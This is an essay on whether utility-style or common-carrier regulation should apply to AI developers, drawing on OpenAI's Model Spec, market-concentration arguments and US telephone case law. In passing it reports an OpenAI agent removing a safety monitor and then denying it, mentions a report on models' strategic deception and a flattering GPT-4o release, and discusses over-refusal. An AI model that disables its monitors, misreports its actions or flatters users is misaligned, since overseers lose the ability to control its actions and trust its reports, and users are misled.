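# What utility-style regulation would mean for the behavior of widely used AI models

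## How utility regulation works and how developers control their models

Telephone companies, railways and electricity suppliers have legal duties that most businesses don't. In the United States, for example, a telephone company must connect anyone who makes a reasonable request and needs a regulator's permission before it stops serving a town, whereas a bookshop can close when it likes, set its own prices and turn a customer away for almost any reason. Some legal scholars and commentators now want to impose similar duties on the companies behind AI models, which raises the question of whether a chatbot could still decline a lawful request.

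In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a new tobacco company. OpenAI wants its models to write the plan without first asking the user to justify the venture ethically. Another company could train its model to decline. A telephone company would have a hard time defending a decision to cut off two people for drawing up the same plan over the phone. Whether a chatbot's maker would be in the same position depends on which duty the law imposed and which part of the product it covered.

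### Carriers, utilities and critical infrastructure

A common carrier is a business that must carry for anyone who pays, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. A telephone company, for example, connects a call whatever the callers plan to discuss. Cherry (2001), in *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation And the Unrecognized Welfare State*, traces the idea to the "public callings" of fourteenth-century English law, which included innkeepers, blacksmiths and surgeons as well as carriers. Anyone in these trades had to charge reasonable prices, serve without discrimination and work with adequate care, whether or not the customer had bargained for it.

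A public utility, such as a local electricity company, provides an essential service under a regulator that supervises its prices, terms of service and withdrawal from the market. Utilities owe old duties like those of common carriers, and some heavier ones. Cherry attributes the heavier duties to the privileges that governments gave utilities, such as the power to take private land for their lines. In return, a utility had to serve a whole territory, build new capacity there even where the price did not cover the cost, and stay until the government let it leave.

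Critical-infrastructure regulation imposes security, resilience and incident-reporting duties on services whose failure would harm a whole society or sector. For example, a company that runs high-voltage transmission lines has to guard its control rooms against intruders and report attacks on them. These duties don't require the company to accept a particular customer or charge a particular price.

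One company can fall under all of these regimes. A telephone network, for example, carries calls for the public, has long had a regulator overseeing its prices, and would do wide damage if it failed. But carriage law protects people a company might refuse to serve, utility law protects customers who have nowhere else to go, and infrastructure law protects everyone a breakdown would harm, whether or not they are customers. The regimes could therefore conflict when applied to AI, though this is an inference, since none of them arose with AI in mind. An infrastructure rule might press a company to block a suspicious user within minutes, while a carriage rule might make it show good cause for the block.

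### The regulator's tools

Lawmakers have never applied the same set of utility rules to every industry. Sitaraman (2026), a Vanderbilt law professor who favors applying utility law to AI, stresses in his primer *AI as a Public Utility* that it was "never a single blueprint." Calling something a utility therefore determines little about how it will be regulated, and each regulatory tool has to be considered separately.

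The duty to serve requires a utility to supply every eligible applicant unless there is a recognized reason to refuse. For telephone service, this duty appears in the Communications Act of 1934, now part of *Title 47—Telecommunications* of the US legal code, which requires carriers to furnish service "upon reasonable request." The word "reasonable" leaves carriers some room to refuse requests.

A nondiscrimination rule requires a company to treat similarly situated customers alike in price, access and quality. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recalls the classic abuse, in which railways secretly gave Standard Oil preferential rates. Responding to the worry that AI companies would have to give their work away, Sitaraman said on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that users would still pay, but on equal terms. The rule also permits some differences. The telephone statute,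 for example, bans "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination between like services but lets carriers charge separate rates for classes such as day, night, press and government messages.

A tariff is a utility's published schedule of prices and service terms, filed with a regulator and binding on the utility. Under the telephone version in the U.S. Code (2011), a carrier may not depart from its schedule, even to favor a customer, and must give up to 120 days' notice of a change. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, can then suspend the change for up to five more months while it holds a hearing, at which the carrier must prove that a new charge is just and reasonable. The FCC can shorten the notice period for good cause, and local telephone companies can file on a faster track of 7 or 15 days.

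Under rate regulation, a public authority controls the prices a company may charge. After a hearing, the FCC can set a carrier's maximum or minimum charge. The same clause of the U.S. Code lets it prescribe the "classification, regulation, or practice" that the carrier must follow. For AI, this neglected power could matter more than the power over prices, because a company's rules about which requests its model declines look very much like a practice.

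Reliability standards set the level of service a supplier must maintain and the precautions it must take against failure, down to trimming trees near power lines.

Utility regulation restricts exit by requiring companies to get permission before they withdraw service. Before a telephone carrier may "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community, it needs a certificate that the public will not suffer. It must also notify its customers in writing, as far ahead as possible, of their right to comment, according to the FCC's *Discontinuance of Telecommunications and/or Interconnected VoIP Service*.

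Separation of business lines bars a company from competing with the customers who depend on it, or requires it to run the competing business at arm's length. For instance, a 1906 US law barred railways from hauling most goods they had produced themselves. Separation is the first of the utility tools that *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) considers for AI.

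Licensing requires a company to get permission before it enters a business, and the authority can attach conditions. Licensing's place in the AI debate is less settled. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) gave entry restrictions and licensing their own heading in a draft of their article, but the published version does not have that heading.

### Where a developer controls what its model does

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and has many uses. Its developer, the company that trains it and offers access to it, can shape its behavior at several points, and a legal duty could cover only some of them.

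The developer first trains the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training uses a huge body of text, then examples and graded answers that teach the model what to do and what to decline. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training wherever it is used.

A developer may write down the behavior it is training its model toward in a document called a behavioral specification. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, assigns every instruction a level of authority and requires the model to follow the higher level when instructions conflict. OpenAI calls this the chain of command. The top level consists of rules that no customer can switch off. OpenAI describes these as mostly prohibitions against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking laws, or undermining the chain of command. Most of the rest of the Model Spec consists of defaults that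 customers can change, such as tone, format or an objective stance.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, and groups its guidance under five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. The other four are keeping harm low, honesty and openness, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and care for those affected. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, firms that build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the remaining limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of instructions at the highest level. OpenAI did move one principle,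 on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, from the top level to one that users can override. The practical effect may be small, but OpenAI made the change on its own authority, whereas a telephone company altering a filed term would have had to give notice and might have faced a hearing.

However, OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, set this remark beside the company's admission a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a new version of the text, can accidentally teach unwanted behavior, and cannot cover every situation a model will meet in use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in a new situation. This makes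 it hard to regulate a specification like a tariff, because a telephone company can charge exactly the price in its schedule, while a developer can publish a rule in good faith and still sell a model that sometimes breaks it.

The remaining controls work after training. System instructions are text that the developer, or a firm using its model, places before the user's conversation, for example to limit a bank's assistant to questions about accounts. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and can block an answer the model would otherwise give. Account bans end a customer's access entirely. Updates change a deployed model, its instructions or its filters, and those meant to reduce harm are called safety updates. Retirement takes a model out of service, so users also lose the manner they had grown used to.

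Developers can substitute one of these layers for another. A developer ordered to stop its model from refusing a type of request could train the model to answer, then block the same requests with a filter or ban the users who make them. A duty that covered only the model's refusals would therefore be easy to evade.

### The model, the API and the application

ChatGPT is an application that people type into, and it runs on a separate layer called a model. Narechania and Sitaraman trace the version that ran on GPT-4 down to Microsoft's cloud computers, and then to chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Other companies' applications usually connect to a model through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send requests to the model. A business customer is a firm that pays for this access and builds its own product on it (confusingly, OpenAI's documents call such firms "developers").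 Outside firms can use a proprietary model only through its API.

OpenAI's Model Spec applies to the models behind all the company's products, including the API platform (OpenAI, 2025). It does not describe "the entire product", since usage policies, monitoring and enforcement are separate. Some of OpenAI's commitments are narrower. For example, its commitment never to use system instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity covers its own deployments, such as ChatGPT, and does not bind a business customer that writes its own instructions.

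Suppose a small firm uses a developer's API to build a product that helps people with tax returns. A duty attached to the API would oblige the developer to sell access to this firm on the same terms as to its rivals. The firm could still instruct the model to discuss only tax. If the duty attached to the application, the tax firm would be accountable for refusing a question about divorce. That seems absurd for a specialist product, but much less so for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users. A duty attached to the model would reach furthest, because every product built on the model inherits its trained behavior.

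Open-weight models fit this scheme badly. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so others can run and alter the model on their own machines. Anyone can get service by downloading a copy, and the developer cannot ban users or update or retire their copies. Most of the duties above assume that the supplier can change or cut off service.

### Three questions for every case

"Service" could mean either access to the model or an answer to each request, because a chatbot, unlike a telephone line, supplies part of the conversation. If it means access, the developer must sell the would-be tobacco magnate an account, but the model may decline to write the plan as long as it declines for everyone. If it means an answer, every refusal of a lawful request needs a reason that the regulator recognizes. The telephone statute's phrase "reasonable request" does not settle which meaning applies,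 because it was written for companies that carry speech and do not compose it. Requiring answers would somewhat reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines lawful and harmless requests, but it would do harm where a request is lawful and dangerous, as questions about disease-causing organisms can be.

A regulatory duty might leave the developer as sole author of the behavioral specification, require the developer to publish the specification and follow it, or let a regulator replace individual rules. OpenAI has already gone some way toward the tariff model voluntarily. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, said that one section was meant to cover every reason OpenAI intends its models to have for refusing. The 2026 revision leans away from the tariff model. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment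 in situations their instructions do not address, and such judgment is hard to set out in a schedule filed with a regulator.

A full 120 days' notice followed by a five-month suspension would delay a safety update by about nine months, whereas OpenAI usually writes its Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Regulators could use the faster routes, and the U.S. Code requires no certificate for equipment changes that do not impair the quality of service. But a new filter that stops the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent may also occasionally stop it from helping a student with chemistry homework, which the student could fairly call an impairment.

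## Proposals to treat AI models as a utility, and whether they fit

Most people who want to regulate AI as a utility worry about market power. They fear a few companies will control something everyone else needs, then overcharge for it or favor some customers over others. They have written much less about what a model should refuse. One plan, for federal charters, would greatly affect model behavior, but it would probably make models refuse more.

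### Who proposes what

Narechania and Sitaraman made the fullest academic case for treating AI as a utility in 2024. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that an oligopoly controls the technology underneath a crowded market for applications. Their remedies include separation of business lines, nondiscrimination rules, rate regulation and interoperability rules, which would make companies' systems work with one another. They also consider public options, meaning AI services that the government would offer. Nearly all of these measures govern how companies deal with each other and with their customers. They come closest to addressing model behavior when they suggest that bias and privacy problems may partly result from market structure. If so, competition might improve what models do without the government regulating behavioral specifications.

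In the October 2026 primer, Sitaraman asks which layers of the industry need regulation and which tools suit each. Utilities have included grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths, and in Sitaraman's view lawmakers always chose them by analogy rather than by checklist. Typically, a utility supplies a service that people use as a means to other ends, in a market where competition doesn't work well. Without a checklist, the case for treating AI as a utility is hard to refute, because showing that AI lacks one of these traits doesn't rule it out, but the case is also hard to prove.

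In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Sitaraman's colleague Ramzanali gives priority to regulating the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of that market and can give some AI companies preferential access to computing power. Ramzanali notes that when railroads controlled 90% of coal transport, states and Congress regulated their prices. Requiring cloud providers to treat customers equally would help a small developer get computing power, but it would not affect whether that developer's model writes the tobacco business plan.

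Senator Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) includes a proposed law on AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own. The law's title, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, suggests a focus on market access. Warner also wants baseline safety expectations, which could affect how models behave.

On the left, Huber and Buck called for utility regulation and a public jobs program in *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (Jacobin, July 2025). They started from what models might do, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and a report for the state of California on models' capacity for strategic deception. The comparison with electricity does not quite fit this worry, because an electricity company has a duty to supply people, whereas a developer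 worried about biological weapons needs to be able to refuse some of them.

A year later, Jacobin (2026) published a debate about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a plan to put 50 percent of the largest AI firms under public ownership. Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella praised the plan, while Cecilia Rikap objected that ownership does not equal control. Rikap's point also applies to model behavior, because someone would still have to write the behavioral specification for a publicly owned model.

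OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the word "utility" at an infrastructure conference in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) reported that he imagined people buying intelligence on a meter, like water, and using it for "whatever they want to use it for." The meter would count tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that at the same event he also hoped to make AI "too cheap to meter." Altman was presumably describing a way to charge for AI, not offering to accept a utility's duties, since OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that no customer can switch off. Taken literally, his remark would mean giving up more control than any of the professors' proposals would, because an electricity supplier does not ask what its customers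 use the power for.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released the plan for federal charters on October 1, 2026. The framework, which is not yet a bill, borrows from the licensing of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would decide whether a company valued at $1 billion or more could stay in the AI business, and smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority for charters. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could later order an emergency shutdown.

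Jayapal is motivated partly by how chatbots behave. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal begins with a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT about drugs and, by Jayapal's account, getting false and dangerous medical information. If a developer needs federal approval for its next model, and its executives must certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, it has strong reasons to make the model decline doubtful requests, whereas a duty to serve would push it to have the model answer them.

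These people do not all mean the same thing by "utility." Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that the term "public utility" is ambiguous between a kind of resource and a kind of regime. Altman meant a resource that people buy by the unit. Jayapal's charter is a regime, and could make sense even if AI were nothing like water. Switching between the two meanings causes problems, because showing that AI resembles electricity would not settle whether the law should control its price, its customers or its answers.

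In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make a related complaint, though they favor regulation. They say a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it relies on laws written for other industries, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

### Is AI an essential input?

People use foundation models as a means to other ends, such as writing software, preparing tax returns and running customer support. The models also have many users. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at over 900 million.

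The popularity of AI models does not show that people couldn't manage without them. Lichtenberg reports that Altman predicts chief executives, presidents and top scientists will soon be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. If he is right, AI as a whole will be essential, but no single company's model necessarily will be. Bread is essential too, and modern governments rarely regulate bakeries as utilities, because a customer whom one baker turns away can go to another. The case for utility duties therefore depends mostly on whether a customer whom one AI company turns away can use another company's model.

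### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Railways are the usual example, since a second line beside the first would be very expensive to build and would carry no additional freight.

Narechania applied the idea of natural monopoly to machine learning in 2022. Training a model is a large one-time expense, while each answer costs little, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a company gains customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable ones.

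Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think this literature is out of date. They say the earlier analyses, including a 2024 RAND study of natural monopoly conditions in the foundation model market, predate a shift in how developers train models and the arrival of cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also argue that the cost of training should be judged relative to the size of the market, and that by this measure it isn't high. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' requests, and both with the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025.

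On those figures, one company could serve all of OpenAI's customers for $6 billion. Two companies splitting those customers would spend $7 billion between them, because each would have to train a model. This still meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but the extra cost is only about 17%, and the lower prices and better models that come from competition could easily outweigh it.

However, $1 billion is almost certainly too low an estimate of the cost of keeping up. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research, development and growth. A rival has to match the research as well as the final training run, and research is a fixed cost too. In their notes, they also mention OpenAI's $110 billion funding round of February 2026. Much of that money presumably pays for computers to serve customers,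 but the size of the round still suggests that competing costs far more than $1 billion. If the fixed cost were $10 billion, one company could serve the market for $15 billion, while two would need $25 billion between them.

Their example of a ping-pong ball factory also makes their case look stronger than it is. They point out that once the first factory is at capacity, a newcomer may be able to build the second more cheaply than the owner could. But an AI company whose servers are at capacity can copy its trained model onto new ones, while a newcomer has to buy servers and also train a model.

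### How long a lead lasts

Goldstein and Salib make a stronger argument about imitation. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib agree but reply that, now that somebody has done the research, anyone can train a model as good as V3 for about the same amount.

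They expect imitation to stay cheap. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training costs halve every eight months, which would cut them to an eighth in two years. Performance also rises slowly as developers add computing power, so a company that spends far less can build a model that is only somewhat worse. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a competitor could have built a parallel line a few years later and undercut the first.

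The spending figures support both sides. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has backed Anthropic, estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. US antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares. The squares of these three shares alone total 2,770, and the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But by the same firm's estimate, OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023 and Anthropic 12%, so OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years, which a monopolist does not usually do. The market was still contested in March 2026, when OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion and Anthropic was narrowing the gap, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite.

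Prices have not followed the pattern expected of a monopoly either. Goldstein and Salib note that in 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor.

Supporters of utility rules can answer that the market may be a series of temporary monopolies, in which some customers would have no good alternative to the leading developer until its competitors caught up. Suppose a security firm needs the best available model to find flaws in hospital software before criminals do. If the leading developer refuses to sell to the firm and an equally good model goes on sale six months later, criminals may have found the flaws by then.

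This argument supports only some utility duties. Under the telephone rules, a dispute over a tariff change can last about nine months, by which time a six-month lead would be over. A standing nondiscrimination rule that applied to whichever developer was ahead would suit temporary monopolies better than hearings about a particular company's terms.

Goldstein and Salib would rather leave the temporary monopolies alone. They cite work by the Nobel-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt suggesting that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to motivate them but can still profit from being first. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they say, the best response might be to do nothing for now. They think utility regulation would be a disaster, because a regulator would have to set quality standards or choose among companies' promises, and even leading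 experts disagree about how to improve AI.

But they are criticizing one version of utility law, in which the government lets one company dominate and then controls its price and quality. Sitaraman's idea is broader. Utility rules can also encourage innovation among the businesses that use a service, by making it reliable and fairly priced. A rule that a developer must sell API access to its competitors would not require anyone to predict the future of AI. The objection is much stronger against a regulator that wrote the behavioral specification, because the regulator would be setting a fixed standard of quality for a product whose best design nobody knows.

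### Network effects and switching costs

A service has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Unlike a telephone, a chatbot would still work if it had only one user. Sitaraman also lists interconnection among the traits that can limit competition, as when postal services in different countries have to pass letters to each other. Models do not normally need this, since a Claude user and a ChatGPT user can email each other the results.

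The argument for network effects in AI is that more users produce more conversations, the developer trains on them, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this loop is strong. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. For a mathematics problem, developers need a way to check the answer, and extra conversations about unrelated topics help little. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data might matter again if models start learning jobs such as an electrician's by watching people work.

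Switching costs are a more plausible source of power. A business can often connect its software to another API fairly quickly, but checking the new model is harder. A hospital that has spent months checking how one model summarizes patients' notes would have to check the replacement too, because the two will make different mistakes. An individual user may have years of saved conversations. Sitaraman would call a company that can exploit this a functional monopoly: it has competitors, but its existing customers cannot easily switch to them.

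Goldstein and Salib argue that differences between models make monopoly less likely, since some people prefer Claude's manner, others prefer ChatGPT's, and many may pay for both. But these differences also leave someone who strongly prefers one model without a close substitute. If its developer changes the refusal policy, that user can leave only by giving up what they liked about the model.

Switching costs might justify duties to existing customers, such as notice of changes or help moving their data. They are a weaker reason to make a developer accept a new customer, who has nothing invested yet and can choose among several suppliers.

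### A technology that keeps changing

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI can be regulated even though models improve quickly, because the basic technology and the organization of the supply chain are fairly stable, and many of the harms do not depend on how good the models get. They also think waiting is risky because it gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves politically.

The layers beneath the model do seem concentrated. Even Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models, though they point out that Google's chips now compete with Nvidia's. The model layer has changed more. The move to reinforcement learning made user data less important soon after Narechania and Sitaraman published their article in 2024, when a rule on sharing such data might have seemed the obvious way to open up the market.

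Railways lost much of their cost advantage when trucks arrived in the 1920s. Goldstein and Salib quote a textbook's complaint that utility regulation often remains after the natural monopoly ends. A law on AI could guard against this by expiring on a set date, or by applying only to developers above a certain market share.

The stability of the industry matters little for rules about model behavior, because the list of dangerous things a model can help with could change every few months even if Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the cloud for another twenty years. A rule about fair access to the cloud could survive those changes, but a list of requests that models must answer would be out of date before the regulator had finished consulting on it.

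### Open-weight models as a way out

A customer who has trouble with every commercial developer can use an open-weight model instead. Goldstein and Salib report that such models consistently match the frontier about six months late and are often free. Someone whose lawful request is refused can download one and, with some skill, train it not to refuse. This weakens the argument for a duty to serve, which is strongest when people have no alternative.

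Downloadable models also undermine the comparison with utilities. Sitaraman observes that utilities tend to sell services rather than goods, which gives them power because customers cannot trade a service among themselves. A model behind an API fits that description, but a downloaded model is more like a good, since its owner can keep it, copy it and pass it on without asking the developer.

Narechania and Sitaraman think that open models may be only an imperfect substitute for other competition, and there are practical reasons to agree. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so most users have to rent a cloud computer or go through a company that does. The power to refuse service then moves to the cloud layer, and only the chip layer is more concentrated. In the Menlo Ventures estimate, only 12% of business API spending went to suppliers outside the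 top three, and open-weight models accounted for only part of that, though spending understates the use of models people can get for free. Companies also have no duty to keep publishing their models, so one that gives away this year's model can keep next year's to itself.

Open-weight models limit safety duties more than duties to serve, because a regulator's order to update or shut down a model will not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Jayapal's framework would require companies to maintain emergency shutdown capabilities. If Congress applied that requirement literally to every developer, it could amount to a ban on publishing model parameters. Customers would then lose open-weight models as an alternative, which would strengthen the case for making the remaining developers serve everyone.

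### Carrying a call and composing an answer

US communications law defines telecommunications, such as telephone service, as transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content." It classifies offering a capability for "generating" information as an information service, to which common-carrier duties do not apply. A chatbot fits the second definition much better because it composes its replies, though this is an interpretation of definitions that Congress wrote long before chatbots could do much.

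Equal treatment is harder to test in a chatbot than in a telephone service. An inspector can test whether a telephone company treats two customers alike by placing the same call from each line. But two people who give a chatbot the same request will often get different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random. The inspector would have to repeat the test many times and look for a consistent difference between the two customers.

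A duty to answer would also need a standard for the quality of answers, which telephone regulators have never had to set for conversations. Suppose the law required a model to write the tobacco company's business plan. The developer could comply with three vague paragraphs, and someone would then have to decide how good a plan the customer was entitled to.

Because a model composes its answers, people also hold its developer responsible for them. Nobody blames a telephone company when one caller gives another bad medical advice, but Jayapal blames the developer when a chatbot gives it, and a jury might too. It would be unfair to punish a developer for a harmful answer that the law required its model to give. Any duty to answer would therefore have to come with some protection from liability, and it would also have to survive the developer's free-speech objections.

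Some utility duties could still fit AI models, even though the models differ from telephones. The old public callings included surgeons, whose work was nothing like passing on a message. A surgeon had to take patients without discrimination, but presumably did not have to perform whatever operation a patient asked for. Similarly, a developer with a duty to sell access could still use its own judgment about individual answers, but it would have a hard time justifying cutting off a business customer for competing with its products.

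## Telephone companies: the duty to carry calls and the permission to block them

American telephone companies have had a duty to serve for generations. They have wanted to refuse service when a customer looked like a criminal, a message was offensive, or a call was probably a fraud, which are much the same reasons AI developers have today. Courts at first allowed few of these refusals, but regulators now permit many more and require some.

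### Cutting off a suspected bookmaker

In November 1939, Russell Brophy and a partner ordered a hundred telephone trunk lines for their office in Los Angeles. They published horse-racing news, and their readers could phone in for the latest information. California's attorney general, Earl Warren, wrote to the telephone company, saying that the two men were supplying information to illegal bookmakers and asking it to cut them off immediately. The company gave them three days' notice that it would end their service.

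Brophy and his partner sued to keep their lines and soon dropped the suit, but a jury later convicted Brophy of perjury for sworn statements he had made in it. A California appeals court overturned the conviction two to one in *People v. Brophy* (1942). A false statement is perjury only if it could affect the outcome of the case. The majority reasoned that whether Brophy had been serving bookmakers could not have affected his suit, because Warren's letter gave the company no right to disconnect him either way.

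The judges reasoned that only the state's railroad commission, which also regulated telephones, could give the company such an order. A commission rule let the company refuse service for a use "prohibited under any law," but passing on racing news was not a crime, even if some recipients went on to take illegal bets. Utilities were "not the censors of public or private morals," the judges wrote, and had no duty to investigate their customers. They compared the telephone company to a railway, which cannot turn away a passenger because its staff believe the passenger is on the way to commit an offense.

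A New York court took a similar position in *Shillitani v. Valentine* (1945). A telephone company did not have to serve an illegal business, but it needed more than "mere suspicion" to refuse service.

California's regulator later made disconnection much easier. It required telephone companies to cut off a customer whenever a law enforcement official stated in writing that the customer was using the line to break the law. In October 1961, San Francisco's police chief invoked this rule against Edgar Sokol, whose club legally sold racing tips to its members for five dollars. The company disconnected Sokol's phones two days later, and they stayed off for two weeks. The regulator eventually found too little evidence that he had used them illegally.

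In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the Supreme Court of California struck the rule down. Before a disconnection, the police would have to convince an impartial tribunal that they had probable cause, much as they would for a search warrant, and the customer had to have a prompt chance to challenge the disconnection. The court also considered making the telephone company check the accusations itself, but rejected the idea with almost no argument because a private corporation would then be acting as both police and judge.

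An AI developer that suspects a user of planning a crime can now investigate, decide for itself whether the suspicion is right, and close the account. If developers owed the duty that telephone companies owed in 1942, suspicion alone would not be enough to cut off a user. The requirements in *Sokol* come from constitutional limits on the state, so they would apply if the government ordered a developer to ban someone, but probably not if the developer acted on its own.

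### Refusing a whole kind of message

Telephone companies have sometimes had more freedom to refuse a whole category of messages than to refuse one suspicious customer. Carlin Communications sold recorded sexual messages over the 976 lines of Mountain Bell, a regional telephone company. Callers paid through their phone bills, and Mountain Bell kept a share. In May 1985, a county prosecutor in Arizona threatened to prosecute Mountain Bell for distributing explicit material to minors, and the company cut Carlin off within days. Its officers then decided to exclude all "adult entertainment" from the 976 lines, even where it was legal.

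Carlin sued. In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the disconnection was unconstitutional because the prosecutor had used a threat against the carrier to silence Carlin before any court had finally ruled the messages obscene. But the court also held that Mountain Bell was free to adopt the new policy as its own business decision.

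The court said that Mountain Bell's duty to serve everyone without discrimination did not prevent it from excluding Carlin's service. The company had excluded every adult message service, not just Carlin's. It faced possible prosecution under obscenity laws, and its policy served the state's aim of protecting minors, although the policy went further than the law did. The judges also doubted whether traditional utility law suited the 976 lines. More than 7,900 callers could listen to the same recording at once, which made the company look more like "a small radio station" than a common carrier.

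One of the three judges, William Canby, dissented. He pointed out that Mountain Bell had adopted its policy about ten days after the threat, and that the state had never withdrawn the threat. His objection would apply to AI too. If officials who could not legally ban a topic hinted that they might prosecute a developer over it, the developer could adopt a rule against the topic and call it a business decision. The majority answered that its ruling protected Mountain Bell from further pressure, so whatever the company did next would be voluntary. That protection helps a company that wants to resist, but it doesn't help customers if the company finds it easier to give in.

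The California Public Utilities Commission (1988) soon took a similar position on recorded messages. It explained that its policy of content neutrality bound the commission itself, and that a telephone company could set its own content rules as long as they complied with the law.

A developer's refusal policy resembles Mountain Bell's in that it covers kinds of content, applies to everyone and prohibits more than the law does. If courts followed *Carlin*, a nondiscrimination rule would still allow most refusal policies. The developer's case might be stronger than Mountain Bell's, because Carlin made the recordings, whereas the developer's own product generates a chatbot's answers. But the Ninth Circuit added that Arizona could make the 976 lines open to all speakers. A legislature that wanted AI models to answer every lawful question would have to say so clearly, and the law would have to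 survive a free-speech challenge.

### Text messages and the freedom to filter

In 2007, the abortion-rights group Naral Pro-Choice America asked Verizon Wireless for a five-digit number to text people who had signed up for updates. Verizon declined, saying it did not accept groups whose content or agenda "may be seen as controversial or unsavory to any of our users," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Can you hear us now?* (2007). Verizon claimed a right to block such messages, Liptak reported in *Verizon Reverses Itself on Abortion Messages*, but it reversed the decision as soon as the refusal became news, blaming an incorrect reading of a "dusty internal policy."

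The Republican National Committee had already run text campaigns, according to ABC News' *Verizon Reverses Decision to Block Text Messages*. In the same article, telecommunications consultant Cynthia Brumfield noted that Verizon could not have blocked landline calls this way. Nobody had yet settled whether a common carrier's duties extended to texts.

Eight consumer and public-interest groups petitioned the FCC to settle whether mobile carriers could block text messages. According to ABC News's *Should Cellular Services Block Unsolicited Text Messages?*, the groups argued that carriers were arbitrarily deciding which speech to allow. The FCC took eleven years to reply and then denied the petition.

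The FCC's December 2018 ruling, summarized in *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019), classified texting as an information service, which kept it outside common carriage. The petitioners had argued that a text simply carries the sender's words to someone else. The FCC replied that carriers also store a text until the recipient's phone is on, split up long messages and shrink photos to fit the screen. If that much processing is enough to make texting an information service, a chatbot would easily qualify as one too.

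The FCC's main practical argument was that spam could spread through texting as it had through voice calls if carriers lost their freedom to filter texts. Because calls come under common carriage, the FCC had generally treated blocking them as unlawful except in specific, well-defined circumstances. Americans received about 30 billion robocalls in 2017, while the estimated spam rate for ordinary texts was below 3%, according to an FCC announcement in The Pine Tree's *FCC Takes Action on Spam Robotext Messages* (2018). The FCC also expected carriers to deliver the messages people wanted, because customers could otherwise switch to a competitor.

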